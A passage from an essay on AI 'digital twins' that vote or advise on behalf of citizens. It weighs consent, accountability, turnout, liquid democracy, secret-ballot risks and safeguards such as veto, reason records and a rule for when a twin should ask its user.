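If this is right, a twin may have nothing to predict, because the view Dina would reach by arguing with her neighbours about the flats doesn't exist until she argues with them. However, Cosmos Institute concedes that modern political systems do little to form citizens. Marking a ballot every few years is very different from sitting on a jury. The argument is therefore stronger against twins that replace people at meetings and in deliberation than against twins that vote where people would have done nothing.

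If twins made voting easier, there might also be more votes. Altman (2026) warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI will make citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent, and erode the deliberation that gives them legitimacy. He is writing about the use of AI to draft laws and mobilise supporters, but twins would also remove the limit that voters' patience places on the number of referendums.

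### The case for a delegate that citizens can dismiss

The present system falls well short of giving citizens equal power. Only about 60% of registered voters took part in Britain's 2024 general election, and non-voters tend to be younger and poorer than voters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that agents that know their users' preferences could take part in public processes on their behalf, which would make participation easier and government more broadly democratic.

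Suppose a town has 500 tenants and 500 homeowners, and 80% of the tenants and 30% of the homeowners support a proposed rent rule. The rule would pass with 55% if everyone voted. If only 30% of tenants and 60% of homeowners vote, and they are typical of their groups, it fails with 47%. If twins then vote for everyone who stayed at home, and are right about 75% of supporters and 75% of opponents, it passes with 52%. Even fairly inaccurate twins can therefore restore the outcome that full turnout would have produced.

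The twins do so only if they are accurate about the right people. If they correctly predict the votes of just 65% of the tenants who support the rule, the rule fails with 49%. This argument is also hard to reconcile with consent, because correcting unequal turnout requires twins for people who don't vote, and those people are probably the least likely to sign up for one. Compulsory voting, which keeps turnout in Australia at around 90%, addresses unequal turnout without predicting anyone's vote.

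Defenders also point out that human representatives guess what their constituents want. In 2018 David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that American state politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were. A twin might well guess better. But a councillor has the right to vote on a bill because she won an election, and she keeps that right even when she guesses wrong.

The best reply is that a twin can have the same kind of authority, while the citizen keeps more control over it. In *One Person, One Bot*, Liat Lavi compares the citizen's agent to a hired lawyer, who uses expertise to pursue a client's aims. The citizen decides how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. Ana could dismiss such an agent immediately, but she would need an election and thousands of other voters to remove her councillor.

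A twin is more answerable than a party in that respect, but less answerable in another. A councillor votes in public, and her opponents and the local newspaper have reasons to expose her mistakes, while hardly anyone except Ana has a reason to check Ana's twin. If she dismisses it, that hardly affects the company, which runs 90,000 others.

Experience with *liquid democracy* gives another reason for caution. In this system, people can hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and groups did worse than when everybody voted. Suppose five people are each right 70% of the time on a factual question, and an expert is right 80% of the time. If all five delegate to the expert, the group is right 80% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right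 about 84% of the time. *Toward Web 4.0* adds that one capable AI agent could accumulate delegations from many users.

### What people say they would delegate

People seem willing to hand over a lot of work but less willing to hand over the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional matters. Many said in their own words that they favoured letting an agent do much of a task while a person kept oversight or final authority. People who worried that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. The survey covered nine areas of life, none of them political.

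An experiment on a political question found a similar ranking. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people took part in three ways of drawing up a budget for AI safety. Their first choice was to join a discussion with AI agents themselves, and their second was to have an agent represent them in it. They ranked the usual alternative last, which was to give their input to a single AI system that reasoned alone. However, these participants had already agreed to spend time on the question, and busy people might rank the options differently.

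In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a small, highly educated group of hospital patient advisers agreed that AI has a role in healthcare (4.29 out of 5) but strongly rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38).

Although surveys can't settle who has a right to decide, they are relevant if a model's authority rests on consent, because many people would consent only to an agent whose decisions they can overrule.

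### Safeguards

In Britain, a voter has to apply for a proxy, the law limits how many people one proxy can vote for, and the voter can usually still vote in person if she does so before the proxy votes. A city could adopt all three safeguards for twins, with the limit set on the share of votes that one company's model may cast.

People who opt in consent only to what they understood at the time. Ana might sign up for votes on street repairs and later find that the city has also used her digital twin to vote on policing. Her consent would stay closer to what she knows if the city asked for separate permission for each policy area, with an expiry date. Enrolling everyone who didn't object would give the city more votes, but it would have a weaker justification for casting them.

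Notifying Ana before each vote and letting her veto it gives her control if she reads the notices and uses the veto. If her twin gets 20 of 200 votes wrong, and she opens a quarter of the notices and corrects every mistake she sees, 15 wrong votes would still stand. The real number would probably be higher, because people often fail to notice when their answers have been changed and seldom revise what their agents write. Reading all 200 notices at two minutes each would take her almost seven hours.

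A record of reasons helps Ana find mistakes faster. Marchegiani's search tool suggests a good format, in which the twin shows her which of her statements it relied on, with their dates. She can then see whether it took a joke seriously or used a remark from ten years ago. A fluent explanation the model writes afterwards is less useful, since it may not describe what produced the vote and may make her trust it too much.

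Records also threaten the secret ballot. Secrecy protects voters from bribes and threats partly because they can't prove how they voted. If Ana can look up her twin's vote, so can an employer or husband who makes her open the file. Lavi replies that armies and banks already protect valuable secrets online, that people care less about political privacy than they did, and that they may no longer need it once power is widely distributed. None of this helps a voter whose husband forces her to show him the record. A partial solution is to let Ana override the twin secretly, so that the record no longer proves how she finally voted.

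### When a twin should ask

A designer could turn Buterin's idea of returning important or doubtful questions to the person into a rule. Let p be the chance that the twin's vote is wrong, H the harm of a wrong vote and c the cost of asking. If asking always gets the right answer, the twin should ask when

p × H > c

Suppose answering a question takes Ana 5 minutes, and she would give up 100 minutes to avoid a wrong vote. If the twin has a 10% chance of voting wrongly, the expected harm is 10% × 100 = 10 minutes. That is more than 5, so the twin should ask her. If she would give up only 20 minutes to avoid a wrong vote on some minor matter, the expected harm would be 2 minutes, and the twin should vote without asking.

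The rule works only if the twin's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that its predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If it reports a 3% chance of error when the true figure is 10%, it calculates a harm of 3 minutes and wrongly stays silent. Earp and colleagues warn that language models can sound confident regardless of how reliable their answers are.

Calibration across the whole population isn't enough. Suppose 900 residents support a proposal and 100 oppose it, and the model is 95% confident in each vote it predicts. If it is right about all 900 supporters and 50 of the opponents, its accuracy is 95%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong about half the opponents, and none of them is consulted. A sample survey would reveal these errors only if it included people whose votes the model predicts with confidence.

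The harm H from a wrong vote is harder to set, because it depends on whose losses count. Suppose the wrong result would lose each of 100,000 residents 100 minutes on average, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Ana's vote decides it. If H counts only her own loss, it is 100/10,000 = 0.01 minutes, and it would never be worth asking her anything. If H counts everyone's losses, it is 1,000 minutes, and the twin should consult her whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. If Ana also minds having a vote cast in her name for something she opposes, H is higher still, however small her effect on the result. More data cannot settle which measure to use. Setting H is a value judgement, and it would be better if Ana made it than if the company that runs her twin did.

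The rule also treats asking only as a way to get information. For the perfect model at noon, p is zero, so under the rule it would never ask. If a vote is a decision, and not only evidence of a preference, Ana has a claim to be asked about some questions even when everyone knows her answer. A designer could meet that claim by letting her list subjects on which the twin must ask her, however confident it is.

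### What the safeguards can repair

How much these safeguards achieve depends on which of the four uses a model has:

| Safeguard | Advice | Default vote | Binding vote | Population estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opting in | Permits use of her data | Authorises the twin | Authorises the twin | Permits use of her data, but may skew the sample |
| Notice and veto | Unnecessary, since she votes herself | Gives her control if she reads the notice | Turns it into a default vote | Nothing to veto |
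| Record of reasons | Lets her judge the advice | Helps her catch a mistake in time | Helps only with later votes | Helps auditors find shared errors |
| Asking when unsure | Tells her where to think harder | Catches errors that the twin flags | Catches errors that the twin flags | A random sample works better |

Advice has the fewest problems to fix, because Ana still makes the decision. A default vote can in principle have her consent, leave her in control and provide some accountability, especially if designers ask for her attention only on contested bills and the subjects on her list.

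A citizen can consent to her twin casting binding votes, but she cannot correct those votes. She might reasonably accept that for small matters, as people do when they appoint a proxy, especially if the permission expires after a few months. It is much harder to justify for decisions that are difficult to reverse, because dismissing the twin afterwards does not undo them.

A model can be used to estimate what a population wants without having a right to decide, provided that someone else has that right. *Habermolt* describes representation as creating a legitimacy gap, because some people make decisions for others. An estimate doesn't change that gap, since the representatives still decide. The council can read that 55% of residents probably support the rent rule, vote against it, and explain its decision at the next election.
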